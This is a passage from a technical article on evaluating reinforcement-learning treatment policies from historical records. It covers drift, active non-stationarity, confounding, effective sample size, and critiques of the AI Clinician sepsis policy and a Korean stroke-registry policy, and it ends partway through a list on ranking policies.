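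*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of public health. Public health has a single history, which is not in a steady state and which nobody can rerun. Analysts can formally restore stationarity by adding whatever is changing, such as the calendar year, to the state. But the process is then not ergodic, because it never returns to a past year.

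They separate three cases:

- Passive change comes from outside, for example from new guidelines or a different mix of patients.
- Active change results from earlier actions. For example, heavy use of an antibiotic can breed resistant bacteria.
- Hybrid change is a mixture of the two.

A passive trend continues whichever policy doctors adopt, but an active trend depends on the policy, so an active trend in the records may not continue under a new policy.

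### Drift in intensive-care records

Many sepsis policies, including the AI Clinician's, come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. To protect privacy, its curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, which preserves the timing within a stay but scrambles the order of the patients. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) reports that this ruled out a study of change over calendar time, and compares weekday with weekend admissions instead. Analysts therefore can't easily check whether a dose worked as well at the end of the records as at the beginning.

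The newer MIMIC-IV includes each patient's approximate period of admission. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) describes how to order patients by year, so that analysts can develop a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones. It warns that splitting patients at random mixes past and future and makes results look too good.

*Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares MIMIC-IV stays from 2008–2010 with stays from 2020–2022. Average heart rate differed clearly between the periods ($p=5\times10^{-8}$) and average breathing rate less clearly ($p=0.038$). Both differences were small and were detectable mainly because there were so many stays.

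None of these studies measured how drift affects a policy's estimated value, and shifts in vital signs alone cannot show this effect. If the hospital admits more patients with fast heart rates but they respond to treatment as before, the estimated transition probabilities are still right, and the analyst only has to update the mix of starting states. The old probabilities are wrong if patients respond differently to treatment.

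Small changes in these probabilities can add up. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, prove that between one episode and the next, the value of a policy can change by at most

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest change in any expected reward, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest total change in the probabilities of the next state. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so values lie between −100 and 100. If 0.05% of the probability moves from one next state to another, $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.001 and the value can change by 9.9. The effect is much smaller for short stays. Over 14 steps, the same shift can change the survival rate by at most about 0.7 percentage points.

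### Forecasting change that comes from outside

If change is passive and gradual, analysts can estimate the target policy's value separately for each past period, fit a curve to these estimates and extend it. In 2020, Chandak and colleagues added confidence intervals and a safety test. Their algorithm replaces an existing policy only if the lower limit of the new policy's forecast is above the upper limit of the existing policy's forecast.

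They tested the algorithm on a simulated recommender system for a user whose interests vary in cycles. The algorithm was supposed to switch to a worse policy no more than 5% of the time. They compared it with a similar algorithm that assumes nothing changes.

| Speed of change | Switches to a worse policy, assuming no change | Switches to a worse policy, with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
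| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Slow change harmed the algorithm that ignored change more than fast change did. Fast change made its estimates so variable that it rarely reached the confidence needed to switch policies, whereas under slow change it reached that confidence with wrong estimates. This algorithm was also unsafe in simulated diabetes treatment, where the patient's sensitivity to insulin varied. A hospital therefore can't dismiss drift just because it is slow. However, forecasting leads to smaller improvements when nothing is changing. In the stationary recommender system, the algorithm with forecasts improved on the existing policy by 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the one without. Forecasting is also unreliable when performance jumps, as it might when a hospital adopts a new drug.

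In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) object that future values are very hard to predict from the period number alone, and that dividing records into many periods leaves little data in each. They use recurring patterns, such as weekly and seasonal ones. To estimate a policy's value next January from three years of evenly spread records, their method takes the records from the three past Januaries and multiplies their importance weights by 12. A regression model then adjusts for other differences between the years. The estimate is unbiased if the model gets those differences right.

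This method could suit a hospital that fills with influenza patients every winter, but the records contain no earlier counterpart to a new treatment guideline. The method also covers only single decisions that don't affect later states, and Shimizu and colleagues tested it on synthetic and recommendation data. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that forecasts helped in tasks with several steps, though only in simulated mazes. As the changes grew larger, performance dropped steeply without forecasts and more gently with them.

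### When past actions cause the change

In their later work, Chandak and colleagues illustrate active change with a robot that does one task a day. It earns 8 points if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out its motors and lowers the rewards for both on later days. Suppose each day of running lowers them by 1%. On any given day, running earns 25% more than walking, so a method that assumes the wear has outside causes will choose running every day. But from the 48th day on, a robot that always runs has earned less in total than one that always walks. After a year, the running robot has about 970 points and the walking robot has 2,920.

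The same mistake distorts evaluation. Suppose the robot has run on a random 20% of days for 100 days, and its owners want to know what would happen if it ran every day. Rewards have fallen by 0.2% a day on average, so a day of running now earns about 8.2 points. Running every day would lower rewards by 1% a day, to 3.0 points after another 100 days. If the owners extend the past trend instead, they will expect 6.7 points.

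#### The method step by step

Chandak and colleagues correct for this by using importance weights twice. $V_i$ is the target policy's value in episode $i$, $G_i$ is the reward actually earned, and $w_i$ is the importance weight of the whole episode. For the robot, an episode is one day.

1. Estimate how the target policy would have performed in each past episode, using $\hat V_i=w_iG_i$. The robot's weight is $1/0.2=5$ on days when it ran and zero on days when it walked.

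2. Correct for the changes that the old policy caused. The wear between today and tomorrow depends on what the robot does today, so the analyst also applies today's weight to tomorrow's estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V_{i+1}\mid V_i]=\mathbb{E}_{b}[w_i\hat V_{i+1}]$$

The left side is the expected value tomorrow if the robot follows the target policy today, and the right side is an average over the records. The robot ran on 20% of days, and each of these days lowered the next day's value by 1%. The right side is therefore $0.2\times5\times0.99V_i$, or $0.99V_i$. This gives the correct decline of 1%, rather than the 0.2% in the records.

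3. Fit a regression that predicts each corrected value from the one before. The earlier value is itself a noisy estimate, and random error in a regression's input usually pulls the slope towards zero. If the errors were unrelated and as large as the true values, a slope of 0.99 would come out at about 0.5, and the forecast would collapse within days. Chandak and colleagues therefore replace each noisy input with a prediction from earlier episodes, which is related to the true value but not to that day's random error. Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable regression.

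4. Apply the fitted rule repeatedly to forecast later episodes. Multiplying 8.2 by 0.99 a hundred times gives the correct 3.0.

#### A fixed manner of change

The method allows the robot's performance to change but assumes that the way it changes is fixed. If doctors follow policy $\pi'$ in one episode, the probabilities of the target policy's possible values in the next must depend only on its present value and on $\pi'$. The same rule must hold in the future. Chandak and colleagues call this assumption higher-order stationarity. The rule can also use several past values, which is necessary if performance goes up and down in cycles, because one value doesn't show whether the next will be higher or lower.

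They acknowledge that the assumption fails for a motor that deteriorates without visible effect and then suddenly breaks. Something similar could happen in a hospital if resistant bacteria spread without lowering survival until the last effective antibiotic stops working. The assumption would also fail if hospitals with equal survival rates had different prospects. One hospital may save 80% of its patients because their infections are mild, and another because it treats severe infections well. An epidemic of resistant bacteria would affect the two hospitals differently. A pandemic or a new drug could change the rule itself.

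#### Results in simulation

Chandak and colleagues ran 30 trials at each speed of change, using 2,000 past episodes to predict performance over the next 200. Besides the robot, they simulated the following:

- a car whose engine weakens with hard driving
- diabetes patients whose response to insulin varies
- an air-ambulance service with four aircraft and 34 zones, in which emergencies vary from outside and aircraft become slower with use

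The bias of ordinary weighted importance sampling grew with the speed of change. A method that handles only passive trends did better. The new method did better than both, even in the diabetes simulation, where all the change was passive. But when change was fast, the new method's estimates varied so much that its errors were sometimes large.

This variance would be a serious problem in sepsis care. In the earlier vasopressor example, weighting two successive 14-step stays instead of one raises the average squared weight from about 1,280 to about 1.6 million. If the change depends on everything a hospital does in a month, the weight has to cover every decision made that month, which is too many for the method to work. The method also gives a single forecast without a confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues say that using it in its current form in safety-critical settings "would be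 irresponsible".

### Differences between patients and between times

Patients also differ from one another in ways that the records don't show. Bian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Off-policy Evaluation in Doubly Inhomogeneous Environments*, model both kinds of difference at once. In their model, the reward of patient $i$ at time $t$ is

$$R_{i,t}=\theta_i+\lambda_t+r(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

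Here $\theta_i$ is a constant for patient $i$, $\lambda_t$ is a constant for time $t$, $r$ is the effect of the recorded state and treatment, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is random error. Transition probabilities have a similar three-part form. The method estimates all the parts together and works backwards from each reward to the patient's first state, as fitted Q evaluation does.

A policy then has several values, and some are much harder to estimate than others. The last column of the table shows the theoretical rates for $N=1{,}000$ patients and $T=20$ steps. These rates leave out constants and slowly growing factors, so only their relative sizes matter.

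| Value to estimate | Error shrinks roughly as | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all patients and times | $1/\sqrt{NT}$ | 0.007 |
| Average over patients at one time | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 0.03 |
| Average over time for one patient | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 0.22 |
| One patient at one time | $1/\sqrt{\min(N,T)}$ | 0.22 |

Adding patients to these records would improve the averages over patients, but the value for one patient would still depend on 20 steps of data.

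The model lets each patient have a different baseline, but in its basic form a treatment adds the same amount to the reward of everyone in a given state, at every time. In this form, a drug can work well for one patient and badly for another only if the recorded state explains the difference. Bian and colleagues also describe a more flexible version.

They first tested the method on simulated mazes and walking robots, with differences of exactly the assumed form added to the rewards. It had the smallest error, or tied for it, in 49 of 64 comparisons. They then tested it in four other simulations that violated the assumption. The method was still usually better at estimating values for particular individuals or times. But for the overall average, a version of fitted Q evaluation that ignores these differences was as good or better in all four. In one simulation, the simpler method's mean squared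 error was 0.01, compared with 0.66 for the new method, and in another it was 0.04, compared with 0.41. An analyst who only wants the average over patients may therefore do better with the simpler method.

Bian and colleagues also applied their method to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III treated over 20 stages. The outcome was the SOFA score, which measures organ failure and is higher for sicker patients. The estimated average score was 7.26 if doctors always gave a high dose of fluid and 6.85 if they always gave a low one. It was 6.51 if they gave a high dose only to patients with a score of 11 or more.

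They motivate the analysis partly by noting that the records cover more than ten years. But time in this analysis appears to mean the stage of treatment, not the calendar year. The patient's constant can absorb a general improvement in care between 2002 and 2012, but the basic model cannot represent a change in how well fluids work. Even if time did mean the calendar year, the records would provide no estimate of $\lambda_t$ for next year.

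### People who tire of prompts

Apps that send prompts can cause active change by wearing out people's interest. Suppose each prompt makes all later ones 0.2% less effective. In a 42-day study with three prompts a day, a prompt's effect falls to 78% of its original strength and averages 88%. A small study would probably not detect this decline. If the app then sends new users five prompts a day for a year, the effect falls to 3% of its original strength and averages 27%. An analyst who assumed that the study's average would last all year would estimate more than three times the actual benefit.

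Ergodicity can help only if people's interest in the prompts recovers. If it returns after a few quiet weeks, the analyst can include recent prompts in the state, as in HeartSteps, and the process will keep returning to earlier states. If it never returns, the state has to include the total number of prompts, which can only rise. Short records then contain no information about people who have received 1,000 prompts, however many people take part.

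### Students who learn

Teaching is supposed to change people permanently, so a student who learns should not return to the starting state. A new class restarts the process but may differ from the last one. Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, point out that students' backgrounds vary from semester to semester, just as patients vary between hospitals in different regions. So the restart theorem's condition that every episode start with the same probabilities may fail.

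Gao and colleagues' study is valuable because they could compare their estimates with what happened to real students. They used seven semesters of records from 1,307 students who learned probability with a computer tutor. Before each of ten problems, the tutor decided whether the student should solve it alone, study a worked solution or solve it together with the tutor. The reward was the student's improvement between tests before and after the course. The tutor followed three policies learned by computer and one designed by experts. Gao and colleagues trained the policies on six semesters of records and tested them in the seventh.

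Only one learned policy did significantly better than the experts' policy, with an average gain of 0.167 against 0.054 ($p=0.04$). None of nine standard estimators selected it. Eight selected another policy and wrongly predicted that it would be significantly better than the experts', and the ninth gave every policy the same value. The ordinary doubly robust estimates were wrong by 18.5 on average, over 100 times the best policy's actual gain.

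HOPE, short for human-centric off-policy evaluation, estimates students' progress at each step by fitting a model whose step-by-step rewards add up to each student's final improvement. At steps where the choice of action seems to matter most, it averages these rewards with those of similar students. It then applies weighted importance sampling. HOPE identified the best policy and estimated its gain at 0.176. A version that averaged over randomly chosen students also identified the best policy, so most of the benefit may come from reconstructing the rewards rather than matching similar students.

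The comparison covers only four policies in one course, and it can't separate the effect of changing classes from the effect of missing information about the students. The predicted significance levels are also unreliable, because Gao and colleagues calculated them from estimates on repeatedly resampled data, and adding resamples makes any difference look more significant. This problem affects both HOPE and the standard methods.

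They also tested HOPE on records of 221,700 hospital visits, where its ranking of five sepsis policies agreed better with the policies' rates of septic shock than the other methods' rankings did. This is weaker evidence than the teaching result because they did not try the policies on patients.

### Clinicians who accept or reject advice

A hospital would probably use a sepsis policy to advise clinicians, who could reject its recommendations. The policy that patients actually receive is then a combination of the advice and the clinicians' response. If clinicians follow the advice with probability $c$ and otherwise treat patients as before, the combined policy is

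$$\pi_c(a\mid s)=c\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-c)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)$$

In the earlier example with ten patients, clinicians who follow the advice half the time give the vasopressor with probability 0.6, halfway between their usual 0.4 and the advised 0.8. Estimated survival is then 65% instead of 70%.

The combined policy is also much easier to evaluate because it stays closer to the clinicians' usual practice. The importance weights for one decision become 1.5 and 0.67 instead of 2 and 0.33. Over 14 steps, the average squared weight falls from about 1,280 to 9. By the same rule of thumb, 20,000 patients carry as much information as about 2,300 equally weighted ones, instead of 16.

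The policy that would work best if clinicians always followed it may not be the best one to recommend if they sometimes ignore advice. Suppose that 90% of patients survive with drug A if clinicians monitor them closely afterwards, but only 50% survive without monitoring, while 80% survive with drug B either way. If clinicians always follow advice, drug A with monitoring is the best recommendation. If they prescribe drug A as advised but follow the advice to monitor for only half of patients, 70% survive, so an advisory system should recommend drug B. Drug A is the better recommendation only if clinicians follow the monitoring advice for more than three quarters of patients. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) develops this idea for Markov decision processes. Its simulations show that ignoring partial adherence can make results much worse, depending on how often people follow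 the advice and what they do otherwise.

These calculations assume that clinicians ignore advice at random. In practice, they may accept it mainly when they already agree with it. A hospital could then record a high acceptance rate even though the advice had changed nobody's treatment. Clinicians may also reject advice because they notice something missing from the computer's data, which could make the combined policy better than the formula predicts. Their trust in the advice may also grow or fade with experience, which is another form of active change.

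*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) presents an algorithm that learns how often people follow its advice and adjusts its recommendations. But the algorithm learns this during use, and records from before its introduction can't show how clinicians will respond. Until a hospital has tried the advice, analysts can only calculate its value for a range of acceptance rates. In the example with ten patients, estimated survival ranges from 60% if clinicians ignore the advice to 70% if they always follow it.

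## Treatments that the records rarely contain

Analysts can calculate this range only because the clinicians in the example gave a vasopressor to four patients in ten. If they had given it to one patient in a thousand, records of ordinary size would contain almost no evidence about its effect. Ergodicity doesn't solve this problem, and it doesn't help when clinicians choose treatments for reasons missing from the records.

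In the relapse example without deaths, which is ergodic, about 2,500 of every 10,000 recorded months begin in relapse. Suppose doctors try a new drug in one relapsed month out of a thousand, so the records contain two or three treated months. If patients recover in one of two treated months, the estimated recovery rate is 50%, but a true rate of either 10% or 90% would produce the same result nearly one time in five. Collecting 100 treated months would take about 400,000 months of records.

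### Effective sample size

The usual check for this problem is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trajectories that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. For importance weights $w_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The table works this out for ten patients. Its middle row is the earlier vasopressor example.

| Weights | Sum | Sum of squares | Effective sample size |
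|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four of 2, six of 1/3 | 10 | 16.7 | 6.0 |
| One of 9.1, nine of 0.1 | 10 | 82.9 | 1.2 |

Correct weights average about 1, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of patients divided by the average of the squared weights. By this rule of thumb, 20,000 sepsis patients gave an effective sample size of 16.

The formula can overstate the effective sample size because it uses only the weights in the sample. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a weight of 500 and all the others have a weight of 0.5. A sample of 100 patients has about a 90% chance of including no patient with the high weight. If it includes none, all its weights are equal and the formula gives an effective sample size of 100, even though the estimate leaves out about half of the total weight.

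Even so, recent studies report very low effective sample sizes. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated a drug policy for stroke patients in a Korean registry and found an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894. Pei and colleagues, whose sepsis policy uses a language model to propose doses, report 1.9 out of 500, with one patient carrying two thirds of the total weight. They also cite an earlier sepsis study with 3.33 out of 2,531.

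A policy can have a low effective sample size without being strange or dangerous. Pei and colleagues also trained a simple model only to imitate clinicians, and its effective sample size was 2.46. Their test patients had fewer than ten decisions each on average, but small differences between two estimates of the same clinicians' behaviour compound with each decision. An average squared ratio of about 1.7 per decision is enough to reduce 500 patients to an effective sample of two or three.

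The stroke policy made only two decisions per patient, so long stays can't explain its low figure of 94 patients. Rhee attributes it mainly to one treatment, an anticoagulant alone, which physicians prescribed to 2.5% of patients and the policy chose much more often. But the largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$. With two decisions, the model of physicians' behaviour must have given at least one prescription a probability below one in 30 million, which is too small to estimate from 45,000 patients. If the 94 patients and the largest weight were calculated from the same set of weights, the average weight was also at least 200 billion instead of 1. The estimated probabilities were therefore badly wrong, and even the figure of 94 patients overstates the evidence.

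Analysts can raise the effective sample size by evaluating a policy that stays closer to the clinicians' own. For 571 patients from a Beijing hospital, Pei and colleagues mixed each policy with the clinicians' behaviour until the effective sample size at every step was at least ten patients and at least 10% of the patients in a validation set. The language-model policy's estimated advantage over clinicians was then 0.058 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.043 to 0.172. It had been 0.214 in the original 500 patients, without this restriction. The hospitals and sets of doses also differed, so the restriction may not account for the whole drop.

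### When doctors know more than the records

Plenty of overlap is no protection against confounding. Suppose that relapsed months are mild or severe at random, with equal probability. Doctors can tell which, and they give the drug in 10% of mild months and 90% of severe ones, but the records say only "relapsed". These are the true figures for 1,000 relapsed months:

| Month | Drug | Months | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
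|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Yes | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Mild | No | 450 | 225 | 50% |
| Severe | Yes | 450 | 135 | 30% |
| Severe | No | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in both mild and severe months. But an analyst who can't tell mild months from severe ones finds recoveries in 170 of 500 months with the drug (34%) and in 230 of 500 months without it (46%). With a monthly relapse probability of 0.1, these rates give the following long-run estimates.

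| Policy | Estimated share of months spent well | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the drug | 77% | 83% |
| Doctors' usual practice | 80% | 80% |
| Never give the drug | 82% | 75% |

An analyst would conclude that withdrawing the drug helps patients, when it would harm them. Although the process is ergodic, longer records only make the wrong figures more precise. The effective sample size would not reveal the error either, because half of the relapsed months still count towards each estimate.

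For the same reason, a policy of withholding treatment from the sickest patients can score well. Suppose 1,000 patients have a very low recorded blood pressure. Doctors give vasopressors to 990 of them, and half survive. They leave the other ten untreated because a slipped cuff gave a wrong reading, and eight of those survive. A policy of never treating such patients then has an estimated survival rate of 80%. If doctors had treated all 1,000, a fitted value model might estimate survival without the drug by extrapolating from patients with milder illness, who often do well without it.

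The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Doctors stop vasopressors when a patient recovers, but also when they move a dying patient to comfort care, and the records show both decisions as a dose of zero. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that relying on correlations with past treatments becomes more dangerous the more new patients differ from those in the training data.

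*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves exactly when merging different patients into one recorded group makes a policy's value impossible to recover. For a single decision, the records are sufficient if and only if, for each action, everyone in a group needs the same importance weight. Evaluating a policy of always giving the drug requires weighting a treated month by $1/0.1=10$ if it was mild and $1/0.9\approx1.1$ if it was severe. Records that merge the two can't support the estimate, however many there are. Under random assignment, the two weights are equal (both are 2 for a coin flip), so the records don't need to include severity.

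Intensive-care doctors don't choose treatments at random. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), those who treated the sepsis patients in MIMIC-III probably based their decisions partly on information missing from the database.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues reported that the AI Clinician's policy had a reliably higher estimated value than the clinicians' care. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

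The lower mortality does not show that the matching doses saved lives. Doctors tend to depart from ordinary doses when a patient responds badly, so a policy that prescribes ordinary doses will match the treatment of patients who are already doing well. The estimated value came from weighted importance sampling, and Rhee notes that the 2018 paper reported neither an effective sample size nor a fitted Q evaluation to check the result.

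Luo and colleagues later tested how much such results depend on the method of evaluation. They compared ten policies on nine measures, using three rewards and 13 groups of patients, in 17,550 evaluations. Some policies were deliberately naive, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the highest dose, and a sound evaluation should rank these below the clinicians' care.

The table gives some of their results for a reward based on an early-warning score of the patient's risk of death. Values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' actual average was −4.39.

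| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Always the highest dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network, a standard learning algorithm | −3.79 | −0.14 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored better than the clinicians. The doubly robust estimates were even less credible, because they put every policy in the table far above actual care. A policy that imitates clinicians should score close to −4.39, but its estimate was −0.36. The value model probably caused an error that large. Luo and colleagues used only linear models, so more flexible ones might have done better.

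The errors in importance weighting have been traced to treatments that clinicians rarely gave. If the true probability of a treatment is 2% and the analyst estimates 1%, the weight doubles. Underestimating a 50% probability by the same one percentage point raises the weight by only 2%. The model of clinicians' behaviour was also least accurate where its probabilities were small. Recalibrating the model made the problem worse, because it pushed more probabilities towards zero and increased the largest weights.

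The results were less alarming when the reward was survival, because learned policies generally scored above the naive ones, though some naive policies still scored above the clinicians. Comparison with naive policies is an easy and useful check, but passing it doesn't show that an estimate is right.

Estimates of basic quantities still differ in more recent sepsis studies. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) reports a value of 9.18 for its policy with weighted importance sampling and 18.42 with fitted Q evaluation. For the clinicians' own care, the values are 8.60 and 17.76. The new policy scores higher with both methods, but by less than 0.7, while the two estimates for the care that patients actually received differ by about 9.

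*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III to compare always giving intravenous fluids with never giving them. The outcome was the SOFA score, apparently added up over time, and lower is better. One estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping intervals. Another, which allows for actions missing from the records, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that didn't overlap. Bian and colleagues, using the same database, had estimated worse scores for constant high doses of fluid than for constant low ones. The studies define the treatments differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a doctor couldn't learn from them whether to give more fluid.

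### How the time step changes the estimate

Critics of the AI Clinician also objected to its four-hour time steps. Sun and Tang cite Jeter and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that such long steps can miss rapid changes in a patient's condition.

Long steps can also hide the order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls in the first hour, a doctor starts a vasopressor in the second, and the pressure is normal again by the fourth. The four-hour summary shows a nearly normal average pressure and a vasopressor, as if the doctor had treated a stable patient. Sun and Tang avoid part of this problem by pairing each summary with the treatment given in the following window. But if the patient's condition changes soon after that window begins, the doctor may be responding to that change, which the summary doesn't include.

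Shorter steps create a different problem for importance weighting, because they increase the number of ratios to multiply. Sun and Tang used up to 80 hours of records per patient. To make results with different steps more comparable, they limited the weight of a trajectory with $H$ steps to $1.438^H$. For a full 80 hours, the limits are:

| Time step | Decisions | Largest weight allowed |
|---|---|---|
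| 8 hours | 10 | 38 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 1,430 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 2 million |
| 1 hour | 80 | 4 trillion |

This limit therefore does little to control the weights when steps are short. The same trajectory can also get a far larger weight when the analyst divides it into more steps.

Sun and Tang also evaluated each policy on data with other time steps. On one-hour data, a policy designed for four-hour steps keeps the same dose level for four hours. On four-hour data, they let a one-hour policy choose a dose at the start of each window and repeated it, because the data don't show how the patient changed within the window. This test can't measure the main potential advantage of a one-hour policy, reacting sooner.

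The good results with one-hour and two-hour steps came from one of two ways of training the policies, and the trends differed between the two. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that the learned sepsis policy could change substantially with the time step, the reward, the patient measurements or even the random seed. Changing the time step may therefore change both the policy being evaluated and the measure used to evaluate it.

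### What fitted value models add when weights fail

Because fitted Q evaluation learns from every recorded step, it can use all 44,894 stroke patients instead of the equivalent of 94.

Fitted Q evaluation also differs from using the values that a learning algorithm assigns to its own policy. The algorithm looks for the treatment with the highest estimated value and so tends to select overestimates, whereas fitted Q evaluation takes the policy as fixed and estimates its value separately. In about 450 training runs on the stroke data, Rhee found that the algorithms' own estimates of improvement were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. Earlier work had found fitted Q evaluation better at ranking policies.

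Fitted Q evaluation still assumes that there is no hidden confounding and that patients' responses to treatment stay constant. The fitted function must also be able to represent the policy's true value, and Rhee acknowledges that nobody can confirm this from these data. For treatments that few similar patients received, the estimate is an extrapolation, and *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) proposes reporting intervals instead.

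Pei and colleagues' results show how the methods differ. Rewards in their study lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can have a value outside that range.

| Policy | Doubly robust | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 |
| Policy similar to the AI Clinician's | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Language-model policy | 0.881 | 0.685 |

The fitted estimates are at least possible, and they rate random doses as worse than the clinicians' care. But the methods give conflicting results on whether the policy modelled on the AI Clinician's is better or worse than current practice, and we can't tell from the records which is right.

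Both methods favour the language-model policy, but they use the same fitted model, and the doubly robust correction here has an effective sample size of 1.9 patients.

Analysts can roughly check the fitted model against the clinicians' care, whose outcome is known. In the test group, 15.2% of patients died and stays averaged just under ten steps, so the average reward was about 0.64 with a discount factor of 0.99. Fitted Q evaluation estimated it at 0.567, about 0.07 too low. The same method estimated the new policy's advantage at 0.118. Errors may partly cancel when analysts compare two policies, but an error this large makes the size of the advantage uncertain.

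### A stroke policy that seemed to help

Rhee's stroke study shows how a fitted model can produce a convincing result from confounded records. The registry covers 129,033 admissions to 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis used patients admitted after a change in national guidelines in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots or lower cholesterol, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. With only two decisions, the evaluation doesn't need ergodicity. Of the 421 patient features, 98.3% hardly changed between the decisions, so the problem was close to a single decision.

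The reward was based on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The score was divided by six and its sign reversed, so that less disability gave a higher reward. The standard reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. A second version added a penalty if the patient's neurological condition worsened early in the hospital stay.

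Rhee trained the policy with an algorithm that avoids treatments with little support in the data, then used fitted Q evaluation to compare it with the physicians' care. The policy's estimated gain was 0.0069 ($p=0.048$) with the standard reward and 0.0101 ($p=0.0002$) with the penalty for early worsening. The larger gain equals 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, far below the one point that Rhee takes as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

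Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To test this, he trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 features recorded before treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation. He then replaced the outcome in the reward with the difference between actual and predicted disability, and adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

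| Disability in the reward | Penalty for early worsening | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | None | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| Unadjusted | Unadjusted | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Adjusted | None | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| Adjusted | Unadjusted | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Adjusted | Adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |

With both adjustments, the gain fell to +0.0025 ($p=0.291$). For disability after one year, the gain among 35,744 patients also fell, from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

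In the relapse example, patients under the doctors' usual care recover in 52% of mild months and 28% of severe ones. The correction subtracts these expected rates from the actual outcomes, which leaves an average of +3.6 percentage points in months with the drug and −3.6 in months without it. The drug now appears to raise the recovery rate by about 7 points, whereas the unadjusted records suggested a 12-point drop. This still understates the true benefit of 20 points, because doctors usually give the drug in severe months, so the expected rate for those months already reflects its benefit.

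Rhee estimates that the stroke correction removed at most 27% of any real benefit. Allowing for this raises the estimate from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still very small. The 27% limit assumes that the treatment helps all patients equally.

It is also unclear why the estimate fell. The predicted disability depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, so subtracting it shifts the true values of any two fixed policies equally, without changing the true difference between them. The fall must come from errors in the fitted model, from information used in the predictions but missing from the policy's state, or from other changes in the comparison. Rhee appears to have trained a new policy for each reward, and the adjusted reward also dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for good recovery. The results show that the apparent gain isn't robust, but they don't establish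 that baseline severity caused all of it.

The E-value, a common test for unrecorded confounding, estimates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the gain of +0.0101 it was 18.37, which suggested that the gain was secure. Rhee argues that this test misses confounding inside the reward. The figure also measures precision more than resistance to confounding. Rhee calculated it by dividing the gain by its standard error, so a more precise estimate of the same tiny gain gets a higher E-value. Treating all 15 cross-validation results as independent, instead of only the three random seeds, raises it from 18 to 302.

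Other checks gave little support for a benefit. Under the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from the fitted one by 0.055, eight times the supposed gain. Rhee also looked directly at further strokes in 32,583 patients. These drugs are mainly given to prevent such strokes, but none of the treatments he compared significantly reduced strokes caused by blocked vessels.

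Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, those who received anticoagulants had about one percentage point more recurrent strokes of all kinds ($p=0.019$), even after adjustment for recorded differences. Rhee warns against concluding that the drugs caused the difference. The treated patients arrived with more severe strokes, and only 527 untreated patients were available for comparison.

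## Too little data, and ranking policies instead of estimating their value

A hospital that has to choose among several policies may only need to know which is best, not the value of each. Dereventsov and colleagues therefore propose ranking policies when data are scarce. Their argument has five steps:

1. The guarantees behind evaluation methods assume that the historical data are ergodic.
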